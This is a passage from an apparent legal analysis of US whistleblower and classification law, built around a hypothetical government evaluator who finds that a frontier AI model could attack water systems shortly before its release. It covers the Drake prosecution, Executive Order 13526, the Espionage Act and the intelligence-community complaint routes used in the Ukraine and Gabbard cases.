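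Four groups had sued by June 2026: the National Treasury Employees Union, the American Federation of Government Employees, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Government Accountability Project. Most of the litigation was on hold until the president named specific posts. His June order allowed it to restart, and the question was still before the lower courts at the end of the month. Bednar expected the challengers to do better there than in the Supreme Court.

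### What the evaluator could expect

A stay can suspend a transfer or a dismissal, but not the model's release. By the time the evaluator could challenge a transfer before the MSPB without the OSC's help, the public might have been using the model for four months.

Despite these changes, an evaluator who is a civil servant in a technical post at CAISI can still go to the OSC, has the easier burden of proof, and can eventually reach a court. The board now has two members, so unlike Bright, the evaluator could get a stay. But the Special Counsel would have to be willing to request it, or the evaluator would have to wait and request it alone. Every official involved before the case reached a court would also work for an agency whose leaders the president can fire, which would matter most if the White House had wanted the finding kept quiet.

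Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation, compared with 72% in a 2024 survey. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the actual drop may be smaller.

A good result would probably look like Bright's, with a payment after a year or more and no return to the old job. To get it, the evaluator would need to prove who knew about the disclosure and when, which is easier with a dated email to a supervisor than with a conversation. The evaluator should also avoid resigning in anger, because the law presumes that a resignation is voluntary. To have it treated as a dismissal, the employee has to prove that the agency forced them out.

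## The Thomas Drake prosecution: classified findings and criminal law

Robert MacLean and Rick Bright lost their posts but were not criminally charged. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, faced ten criminal charges. He had helped government auditors examine a wasteful surveillance programme and later spoken to a newspaper reporter. The prosecution collapsed in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. An evaluator with a classified finding can learn from his case that judges give little weight to a leaker's reasons and that even a failed prosecution can do serious damage.

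### From the auditors to the newspaper

Drake became an NSA employee in August 2001, after about ten years there as a contractor. He worked on management and efficiency, not on intercepting communications. In January 2003 the Defense Department's inspector general asked him to be a witness in an investigation into a complaint that the NSA had wasted money on a programme called Trailblazer and passed over a cheaper, more workable one called ThinThread. Both were data-mining programmes, but ThinThread automatically encrypted data about Americans, according to the blog emptywheel. Drake exchanged hundreds of emails with the investigators and often delivered documents by hand. In 2004 the inspector general concluded that the NSA had used its resources inefficiently in developing Trailblazer.

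Drake's lawyers wrote in *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (Wyda and Boardman, 2011) that he went to a Baltimore Sun reporter only after helping with the audit and emailing the NSA's director about his concerns. *Indictment* (Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, 2010) alleges that he opened an encrypted email account under an alias and that he and the reporter exchanged hundreds of messages.

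FBI agents searched Drake's home in November 2007. The NSA suspended his clearance, and he resigned the following April to avoid dismissal. His intelligence career had ended two years before the grand jury indicted him.

### What prosecutors charged and what Drake admitted

The indictment described Drake as a source for many of the reporter's articles, including some that contained classified information, but none of its ten counts charged him with disclosing anything. Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* reports that an earlier draft included broader charges. Legal experts told the magazine that keeping documents is easier to prove than disclosing secrets.

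| Allegation | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gave classified information to a reporter | None | Drake denied it, and no court decided |
| Kept five classified documents at home | Five counts, up to 10 years each | Prosecutors dropped them |
| Destroyed evidence | One count, up to 20 years | Prosecutors dropped it |
| Lied to FBI agents | Four counts, up to 5 years each | Prosecutors dropped them |
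| Used the NSA's network to get information for an unauthorised person | One misdemeanour, up to 1 year, added in the plea deal | Drake pleaded guilty |

The penalties come from the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Charged with Illegally Retaining Classified Information* (2010) and the plea agreement. Half of the original counts concerned what Drake allegedly did once the FBI was investigating, and obstruction carried the longest maximum sentence of any count. An evaluator who deletes messages or misleads an agent could therefore face more serious charges for that than for the disclosure.

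In the plea agreement, the Department of Justice (2011) and Drake agreed that he had passed on "official NSA information", but they did not call it classified. The department's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011) quoted an official who said Drake had illegally accessed "classified NSA computer systems", a phrase that is easy to misread as an admission that he leaked secrets.

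The felony case failed because of the Classified Information Procedures Act, under which a judge decides before trial how each side may use classified evidence. The judge's rulings would have put highly classified information into public exhibits without unclassified substitutes. The NSA decided that this would harm national security, so prosecutors dropped the felony counts.

Judge Richard Bennett sentenced Drake to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. The prosecutor also asked for a $50,000 fine, partly because Drake had just won a $10,000 whistleblowing prize, but Bennett refused. In *Handling of Drake Leak Case was "Unconscionable," Court Said*, Aftergood (2011) reports that Bennett called the two and a half years between the search and the indictment "unconscionable." By then Drake had spent more than $82,000 on a private lawyer, lost a university teaching job and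 taken work in an Apple store. He was five years short of qualifying for a federal pension.

An evaluator might not be offered a plea deal like Drake's. Drake admitted, roughly, to using his authorised computer access for a forbidden purpose, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a forbidden purpose alone does not mean a person "exceeds" authorised access. In 2018 Congress also raised the maximum penalty for another common lesser charge, removing classified documents, from one year in prison to five.

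### Who may classify a test result

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules on classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, confirmed in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order was still in force in August 2026.

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

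- The official has "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.
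- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information can be classified "Confidential" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, "Secret" if the expected damage is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the classifying official must leave the information unclassified, although nobody can enforce that rule in court.

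Ordinary evaluators rarely have authority to classify new information, but they must carry existing markings over to any document in which they copy or summarise classified information. An evaluator who produces an unmarked finding and believes it needs classification must protect it and send it to an agency with the right authority, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A conscientious evaluator could therefore withhold an unclassified finding until well after the model's release.

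The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". That rule would cover a study of how models represent grammar, but probably not a test of whether a model can take over a water plant.

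The ban on concealing error looks more promising, because superiors who ignored a warning have an obvious motive to hide it. But there will often also be a genuine security reason for the marking, and the evaluator would have to show that its only purpose was to conceal error.

Employees who believe in good faith that a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The agency must offer an impartial review and may not punish them for asking. Under the implementing rules, the agency has 60 days to give a first response. If it has not responded after 120 days, the employee can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting for the panel, including requests from the public, and more than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. The information stays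 classified in the meantime, so a challenge would give the evaluator a dated record of the objection but would not get the finding declassified within ten days.

In exceptional cases, an agency head can declassify information because the public interest outweighs the harm, and courts cannot review that decision. In July 2026, President Trump said that Bill Pulte, then the acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that Pulte could expose cyber exploits or get people killed. A senior official with declassification authority can therefore lawfully release a finding that an evaluator could go to prison for disclosing.

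### A private model, but the government's results

A developer owns its model, but CAISI produces its own test results, so the government can classify them. The water-utility finding also fits the classification category for infrastructure vulnerabilities. The June 2026 executive order rests on the same view, since it created classified benchmarks for private companies' models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*).

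The government would have more trouble classifying what a company discovers on its own. If the developer's staff ran a similar test at the company's expense, the government would neither own the result nor have commissioned it. Sending CAISI a copy would not obviously give the government control over the company's original. That would change if the company did the work under a government contract or used a classified benchmark.

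An outside researcher who found the same ability after release could normally publish it too. The evaluator could not simply officially confirm such a report, because under the order an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the same information.

### Nuclear findings can be secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, restricts some information without requiring an official to designate it. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the government can remove it from the category. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the act, and the Energy Department has separate procedures for challenging the status of such data.

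If an evaluator asks a model for help with a nuclear weapon and gets a correct, unpublished design detail, the transcript might be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen. This could be true even if the model worked out the answer from public sources and the test ran on an unclassified computer. No court appears to have ruled on this. Saying only that the model gives dangerous nuclear advice reveals much less than the transcript would, but an expert who confirms which answers are right may reveal a great deal.

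In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to win a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the act's "born secret" rule is constitutional.

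Employees and contractors who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person face a fine of up to $12,500. They face up to ten years in prison if they have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to life if they intend that result.

### The main offences

No single American statute makes every leak of classified information a crime. Prosecutors choose among several, and these four matter most to an evaluator:

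| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d) and (e), part of the Espionage Act | Giving national defence documents or information to someone not entitled to them, or keeping them after a duty to hand them over | Wilful; for information as opposed to documents, also reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
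| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Removing classified material without authority | Knowing, with intent to keep it at an unauthorised location | 5 years |
| 50 U.S.C. 783 | A federal employee giving classified information to a foreign government's representative without authority | Knowing, or having reason to know, that it is classified and who the recipient is | 10 years |

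Section 783 could apply to an evaluator who emailed the finding to a trusted colleague at UK AISI without approval, because it covers disclosures to allied governments as well as hostile ones. Section 798 would probably not cover the water-utility finding, but it might cover a finding that a model can break a cipher the government uses.

Section 793 is the most likely charge. It protects documents and information "relating to the national defense" and does not use the word "classified" to describe them. The Supreme Court approved a broad definition of that phrase in 1941, and information on how to attack the country's water systems would probably meet it.

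Drake's lawyers argued that the section was too vague to enforce. Judge Bennett rejected that argument in his April 2011 ruling, *Memorandum Opinion*. He held that in a case about documents, prosecutors need only prove "simple willfulness", meaning the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A person who hands over a document usually has its markings and contents as a warning. For information without a document, such as a spoken account, prosecutors must also prove the "reason to believe" element.

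Judges have disagreed about what that element requires. In 2006 a Virginia court read it as requiring a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Lawyers disputed the point again in the prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* in his case, and in 2012 Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected the bad-faith requirement. An evaluator who telephones a reporter instead of sending the report therefore has a somewhat better defence, but not a reliable one. The warning would be evidence against the evaluator, since someone who says that a model could cripple the water supply will struggle to deny having reason to believe the information could injure the country.

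### Why a good motive is not a defence

Section 793 has no exception for disclosures that serve the public, and judges have declined to add one. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a navy analyst who gave satellite photographs to a magazine. The court found no sign that Congress meant to exempt leaks to the press.

The prosecutors in Drake's case asked Judge Bennett to keep evidence of whistleblowing from the jury. Welch and Pearson (2011), in *Government's Reply to Defendant's Response to Motion in Limine to Preclude Evidence*, argued that this evidence would help prove guilt, because if Drake took documents home to reform the NSA, he took them deliberately.

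In his April ruling, Bennett held that Drake's alleged status as a whistleblower made no difference to whether the section was constitutional. He reasoned that Drake remained free to criticise the NSA and report waste, and that the charges concerned only the documents in Drake's house. Bennett also wrote that intelligence employees could complain "without fear of reprisals", but the provision he cited belongs to the WPA, which excludes NSA staff.

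The government's case for ignoring motive is stronger than it may look. Welch and Pearson warned that national security "would crumble" if every individual could decide what to protect. An evaluator who sees one test may not know that the NSA is using the same weakness against a hostile government's network. A jury could weigh the benefit of the disclosure against the harm only after the harm had happened, and the government might have to reveal more secrets to prove it. Prosecutors still have to show wilfulness, so this is not strict liability in the usual legal sense, but a good motive is no defence.

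That argument assumes that officials classify information sensibly. One of the five documents in Drake's indictment was an email headed "What a Success", which congratulated NSA staff. J. William Leonard, a former head of the Information Security Oversight Office who advised Drake's defence, said that the email contained no technical details and that he had never seen a more wilful case of improper classification. The NSA declassified the email during the prosecution.

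Leonard filed a formal complaint in July 2011. The office's new director, John Fitzpatrick, rejected it seventeen months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (2013). Fitzpatrick found no violation and said he had no power to judge the decision to prosecute. He also pointed out that prosecutors choose documents they can risk showing in public, which is a fair reason not to treat this email as typical of the NSA's secrets.

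Leonard replied that the original marking was probably a reflex, but he was troubled that senior officials then used it to justify a felony charge. Under the executive order, officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently misclassify information are liable to the same sanctions as employees who leak it. Leonard said no official had ever been punished for misclassifying, and Fitzpatrick acknowledged that agencies police overclassification less than they police disclosure.

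A defendant can argue at trial that an improperly classified document does not relate to national defence, but that argument offers little protection before trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Thomas A. Drake* records that Drake asked the court to dismiss one count because the document was unclassified, and the judge refused. Overclassification is a good reason for someone independent to check the markings before a prosecution starts, but a weaker one for letting each evaluator decide alone, since evaluators can also misjudge what is harmless.

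### Agreements that last for life

People who receive classified information sign Standard Form 312, the government's usual nondisclosure agreement. They promise never to give the information to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it, and to check with an authorised official when unsure whether something is classified. The promise continues after they leave, and the government can seek a court order to stop a breach or claim any money earned from one. The form includes the statement of whistleblower rights that federal law requires.

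Staff with access to especially sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement that requires prepublication review, in which the agency reads their writing on related subjects before they share it with anyone else. Between 1989 and 2001, Drake signed five NSA security agreements, which all required this review and covered both classified information and information still "in the process of a classification determination." An evaluator bound by similar terms could not publish a finding quickly, before officials had decided whether to classify it.

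The Supreme Court backed prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still ruled 6 to 3, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp must surrender all his profits from the book, because skipping the review was itself a breach of trust. This remedy was civil, and failing to submit a harmless manuscript is not in itself a crime under the Espionage Act.

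Five former officials challenged the modern prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), arguing that the rules of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office were vague, slow and open to abuse. The appeals court that had decided *Morison* accepted that they could sue, but held that the restrictions were reasonable under *Snepp*. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

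### The classified finding, ten days before release

In the classified version of the running example, the evaluator can lawfully take the "Secret" report to an inspector general or certain members of Congress, but might also consider four other options.

Telling the press is the riskiest option. Sending the report would fall under the documents part of section 793, and neither the superiors' inaction nor the danger to the public would be a defence. Even taking the report home in preparation could be an offence. Drake's light sentence is a poor guide to the risk. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news outlet one classified report about Russian hacking, and in 2018 a court sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

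**Telling the developer** would do less harm, because the company could fix the problem quietly and has good reason to keep it secret. Prosecutors might well decide not to bring charges. But owning the model does not entitle the company's staff to the government's classified results, and a spoken warning could still violate section 793. The evaluator should ask for permission. In an imminent threat to life, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or designee approve disclosure to people who lack clearance. Unlike the Commerce Department's emergency exception for public statements, the order never lets employees act without approval, so the decision would return to the agency that has not acted.

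Publishing a summary without methods would keep the attack code from criminals, but classification covers information as well as documents, so a classified conclusion stays classified when it is restated in plain English. The author of a classified report must mark which portions are classified, so a "Secret" label at the top does not mean that every paragraph is secret. If the paragraph stating the conclusion is marked unclassified, the evaluator's criminal risk is far lower, though other secrecy rules still apply. Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new. The best approach is for the evaluator to ask at the start for an unclassified conclusion, with the methods in a classified addendum. The order tells agencies to use such an addendum whenever practicable.

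**Speaking after resignation** would not protect the evaluator, because section 793 applies to former employees and the nondisclosure agreement has no end date. The evaluator could still say that the government should publish more test results, or that CAISI is badly run, as long as the criticism revealed nothing classified. If the agreement required prior review on the terms of the standard form for sensitive intelligence, the agency could take up to 30 working days to respond, and by then the model could have been on sale for a month.

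## The Ukraine and Gabbard complaints: reporting classified concerns to Congress

An evaluator with a classified finding can avoid Thomas Drake's legal trouble by reporting it only to people who may lawfully receive it, chiefly inspectors general and certain members of Congress. Such a report can take weeks or months to reach Congress, as happened with two complaints from intelligence employees. In 2019 Justice Department lawyers delayed a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, and Congress got it about three weeks late. A later complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who was director of national intelligence until June 2026, took more than eight months to reach a handful of congressional leaders.

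### The procedure and its deadlines

Both employees relied on the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act created a way for intelligence agency staff, people on loan to the agencies and the agencies' contractors to report an "urgent concern" to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Despite its name, the original act did not ban retaliation.

The employee complains in writing to an inspector general and confirms that they intend to tell Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Once the agency head receives the complaint from the inspector general, the agency head has seven days to forward it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees directly, but must first get instructions from the agency head on how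 to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and courts cannot review the agency head's or inspector general's actions under this procedure.

Both complaints went to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose office is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The director therefore acted as the agency head.

| Step | Deadline | Ukraine complaint | Gabbard complaint |
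|---|---|---|---|
| Employee complains to the inspector general | None | August 12, 2019 | May 21, 2025, after a one-page version in April |
| Inspector general assesses credibility | 14 days | August 26: credible | June 4: unable to decide |
| Director forwards the complaint | 7 days | Missed; Congress received it on September 25 | Apparently never triggered; eight leaders got access on February 2, 2026 |
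| Director gives instructions for direct contact | None | Not needed | Requested on June 6, 2025; still missing on February 24, 2026 |

### The Ukraine complaint

The employee who complained in 2019 believed that Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to help his re-election campaign. White House officials had described the call to the employee, who had not heard it. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in the employee but still judged the complaint credible and urgent.

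The acting director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward the complaint. His office consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding. At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. The counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that a diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community. The office thought any possible crime should go to the Justice Department instead.

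Atkinson had reasoned that the intelligence agencies help protect American elections from foreign interference. The lawyers answered that an inspector general's job is "to watch the watchers" and does not extend to every threat the agencies monitor.

Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Congress received the complaint on September 25, the day the government published the legal opinion. About 70 inspectors general then signed a letter calling the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", according to The Washington Times (2019). They also warned of a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The Office of Legal Counsel stood by its opinion and replied that the director's interest in a subject did not make that subject an intelligence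 activity.

The lawyers had a reasonable argument about the wording, but their opinion also let the president's own Justice Department decide whether a complaint about the president would reach Congress. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* had identified who had the final say as one of several unclear points in the law. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* show that Congress also dropped the requirement that the activity complained about fall under the director's authority. It now has to be an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government", and the problem has to be a matter of national security.

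### The Gabbard complaint

The 2022 changes did not set a deadline for the director's instructions, and the next well-known complaint stalled at that step. Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit that represents the employee who complained, listed the dates in a letter to the general counsel of Gabbard's office. The letter is one side's account, but it quotes a letter from the inspector general that confirms the main dates.

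The employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason. On June 4, 2025, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 6, the employee asked for instructions on contacting the committees. On June 9, after getting new evidence, Johnson found the first allegation not credible and still could not assess the second.

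Nobody told the employee about that second decision until February 2026, according to Whistleblower Aid, although the law requires notice within three days. Johnson's office asked for the instructions at least once a month. The employee's lawyers wrote to Gabbard directly in November but still did not receive them.

On January 30, 2026, Gabbard gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. On February 2, the day the Wall Street Journal revealed the delay, Christopher Fox, by then the inspector general, made it available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the intelligence committees. They had to read it and hand it back without taking notes.

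Gabbard's office denied blocking the complaint. It said that the employee had caused the difficulty by putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form, that the law set no deadline for instructions, and that showing the complaint to the eight leaders had satisfied the duty to inform Congress. Gabbard also said her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding. The employee's lawyers replied that the original form was a single page without the most sensitive material, and that investigators had asked for that material later.

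Fox supported part of the government's account. According to KRDO, he called the underlying report the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern complaint. He also thought the complaint did not describe an urgent concern, but said he had to respect his predecessor's decision.

The complaint may have been weak, and the secrets in it were probably real, but neither point explains the delay very well. The law lets an employee approach the committees even when the inspector general finds a complaint not credible. The missing instructions were about how to protect the secrets on the way to the committees, and former officials told NBC News that agencies can usually settle such security questions in days or weeks, according to Newser's *More Emerges on Complaint Against Gabbard*.

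Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote that the employee still had no instructions as of February 24 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The version of the complaint they had read was heavily redacted. When members asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which normally protects the president's communications with senior advisers. An evaluator's complaint could likewise reach Congress without the test report that proves it.

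### Would a dangerous model be an "urgent concern"?

A dangerous finding about a frontier model is probably not an "urgent concern" by itself. The definition covers a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in a federal intelligence activity, and a company's model is not a government activity. CAISI's own testing would not qualify either, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not an intelligence agency.

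The NSA's classified testing is a closer question. An NSA evaluator could complain that the agency measured a grave danger to water systems and then ignored the result. That complaint describes a deficiency in how the government runs its testing, and it plainly concerns national security. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2019 reasoning gives it some support, because the office accepted that an inspector general could examine whether the director had properly used any powers to prevent election interference, but could not investigate the foreign interference itself. Similarly, an inspector general could examine how the NSA handled the test, but not whether the developer had built a safe product.

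The government could object that the model tests are not "intelligence activities", because the Office of Legal Counsel tied that term to work that the agencies do under a 1981 executive order on intelligence, and the tests are done under the June 2026 order. The evaluator could answer that studying threats to computer networks is ordinary NSA work whichever order it is done under. The definition also excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters", so officials might say that they had considered the result and made a policy choice not to seek a delay. The evaluator would have a stronger reply if the agency had broken its own procedures or if nobody had made a decision.

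Two other situations would fit the definition of an urgent concern better. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded that an outsider's conduct can count if the outsider defrauds an intelligence agency, so a developer that rigged its model to fail the NSA's test could be the subject of an urgent concern. The definition also covers making false statements to Congress about an intelligence activity, or wilfully withholding material facts about one. It would apply to an official who told a committee that no model had crossed the hacking threshold, knowing that one had.

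Since 2022 the inspector general has decided these questions, so the Justice Department should not be able to overrule a generous reading as it did in 2019. The U.S. Code still prints the older definition in the section covering NSA staff who complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. Congress reorganised the inspector general laws in the same month that it changed the definition. The newer definition probably applies, but an NSA evaluator could avoid the dispute by complaining to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community instead.

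### Protection for staff outside the WPA

The WPA excludes seven bodies by name in section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Besides the NSA, they are the FBI, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and three Defense Department agencies: the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

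The president can add any agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the personnel action the employee is challenging. CAISI's main job is testing commercial models, so it would be a poor candidate. The act also excludes the Government Accountability Office.

The FBI has its own whistleblower rules. For employees of other intelligence agencies, the main protection is section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It forbids reprisals for lawful disclosures to supervisors, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. It does not protect disclosures to the press.

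Section 3234 covers a disclosure about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so the information does not have to be an urgent concern. An NSA evaluator who reported the water-utility finding to an inspector general could therefore be protected from reprisals even if the finding did not qualify for the special route to Congress.

Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in October 2012, works alongside the statute. According to *House Report 115-342*, it bans retaliation through security clearance decisions as well as personnel actions. Its list of permitted recipients is shorter than the statute's, running from the employee's direct supervisors to the agency head, the relevant inspectors general and the director of national intelligence.

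The weakness of section 3234 is its enforcement, which Congress left to the president, using procedures like those for WPA claims. In practice, an employee complains to the agency's inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend reinstatement or back pay, but the agency head decides. The employee cannot take the case to the OSC or the MSPB, and the directive states that it creates no rights that a court can enforce. Rick Bright's case took fifteen months, but he negotiated knowing that he could eventually appeal to a judge, whereas an NSA evaluator would have to rely on the agency accused of retaliating.

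That makes the independence of inspectors general especially important. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them. In May 2025, while the Gabbard complaint was pending, Gabbard placed one of her advisers in the inspector general's office. Her press secretary said he was part of a transition team and had found the office politicised. Fox, who took over as inspector general that autumn, had also been Gabbard's aide, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. None of this proves that anyone interfered with the complaint, and Fox defended Johnson's decision even though his own view of it differed. But an employee deciding whether to use the lawful route or go to a reporter may not trust people so close to the official they are accusing.

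### What CAISI's staff may disclose

The WPA still covers a CAISI civil servant, but it treats classified information differently depending on the recipient. Section 2302(b)(8)(A), which governs disclosures to the press, among others, has exceptions for disclosures that a law or an executive order prohibits. Those exceptions mattered in Robert MacLean's case.

Section 2302(b)(8)(B) covers disclosures to the OSC, an agency's inspector general or an employee whom the agency head has designated to receive them. It contains no exception for classified information or trade secrets. The usual reasonable-belief test applies, and the evaluator must still make the disclosure through secure systems and to people with the right clearance.

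Section 2302's definition of "agency" excludes the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the phrase "the Inspector General of an agency," read literally, leaves out the inspectors general of those two bodies. A court might read the phrase more broadly, but a CAISI evaluator would be safer reporting to the Commerce Department's inspector general or the OSC.

Section 2302(b)(8)(C) covers disclosures of unclassified information to Congress, including any committee. It covers classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

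Suppose Commerce officials marked the water-utility report "Secret" because it describes weaknesses in infrastructure. Commerce is outside the intelligence community, so the act should protect the evaluator for giving the report to a committee that can lawfully receive and store it. That should hold even though the secretary of commerce did not personally classify the report, as a strict reading might require. Agency heads routinely delegate classification, and Congress can hardly have meant to protect only the few documents they mark themselves.

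The result changes if the NSA classified the information. An evaluator who runs the NSA's classified benchmark at CAISI must carry the NSA's markings over to the report, and the NSA is part of the intelligence community. The evaluator could argue that the NSA's power to classify comes through the secretary of defense, whose department as a whole is not an intelligence agency. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would defeat most of the restriction. Even if the argument succeeded, a score on a secret benchmark might reveal an intelligence method.

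| Who classified the finding | Inspector general at Commerce, or the OSC | Committee with authority to receive it | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | WPA protects the job | WPA protects the job | Depends on whether a statute forbids release |
| Commerce | WPA protects the job | WPA protects the job, if no intelligence sources or methods are included | No WPA protection |
| NSA | WPA protects the job | Probably no WPA protection under (b)(8)(C) | No WPA protection |

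The government has a real interest in limiting who can pass on the NSA's secrets, since an evaluator at Commerce may not know what else a score would reveal. But the rule also lets officials remove protection for telling Congress about a finding by choosing the NSA's test over CAISI's, even if the finding is the same.

### The older right to inform Congress

Section 7211 of Title 5 may allow government evaluators to report classified concerns to Congress. It bars anyone from interfering with or denying federal employees' right to petition Congress or to "furnish information" to either chamber, a committee or a member. Congress first passed it in 1912, after Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft ordered officials not to approach Congress without permission. It has no exception for classified information and no list of excluded agencies.

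Under a similar sentence in section 2302, the list of prohibited personnel practices does not authorise punishing an employee "who discloses information to Congress". The evaluator could argue that the two provisions together also protect the NSA-classified report.

I would not rely on that argument alone. If every disclosure to Congress were already protected, the conditions in section 2302(b)(8)(C) would have no purpose. Section 7211 also provides no procedure or remedy, so an employee who suffers retaliation must find one elsewhere. The executive branch has also long maintained that the president controls access to national security secrets. The Office of Legal Counsel repeated in 2019 that laws requiring subordinate officials to give classified information to committees raise constitutional concerns.

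Section 7211 is more useful for an unclassified finding. A supervisor at CAISI who ordered an evaluator never to speak to Congress about the water-utility result would directly interfere with the right it protects. The WPA also bars agencies from enforcing nondisclosure agreements that stop employees from telling Congress or an inspector general about such a danger, even if the agency has promised a developer confidentiality.

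### The classified finding and the ten days

If Commerce classified the report, the evaluator could give it to the department's inspector general and to a committee on the first day, because the WPA imposes no waiting period. Finding committee staff with the right clearance and a secure room might take a day or two. Congress could not pass a law before the release, but a committee chair could call the secretary of commerce or the developer. The department had already used export controls against two models in June 2026.

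If the NSA classified the finding, the evaluator should go to the Commerce Department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and ask that office to alert Congress. An inspector general can act quickly but doesn't have to, and cannot require a company to wait.

An evaluator employed by the NSA, or on loan to it, could try the urgent-concern procedure. Its two main deadlines total 21 days, so Congress might receive the complaint eleven days after the release even if every official obeyed the law. Starting with the NSA's own inspector general could add another seven days. These are maximums, and an inspector general who understood the danger could finish the review in an afternoon, but in both the Ukraine and Gabbard complaints the inspector general took the full 14 days. If the inspector general did not find the complaint credible, the evaluator would need the same kind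 of instructions that the employee in the Gabbard case spent months requesting.

The evaluator can reduce the risk of delay by putting as little classified information as possible in the first filing. In one page, the evaluator could report that a test found a serious danger, that officials have not acted and that the release is ten days away, then send the classified report by whatever secure method the inspector general chooses. The one-page filing might still need a classification check.

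The procedure also lets anyone who has filed with the inspector general tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, immediately and without approval, that they filed and on what date. They may not describe the finding. But a member who heard on the first day that an evaluator had filed an urgent complaint could ask the NSA's director about it while there was still time to delay the release.

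## Franz Gayl's security clearance: defence staff, soldiers and contractors

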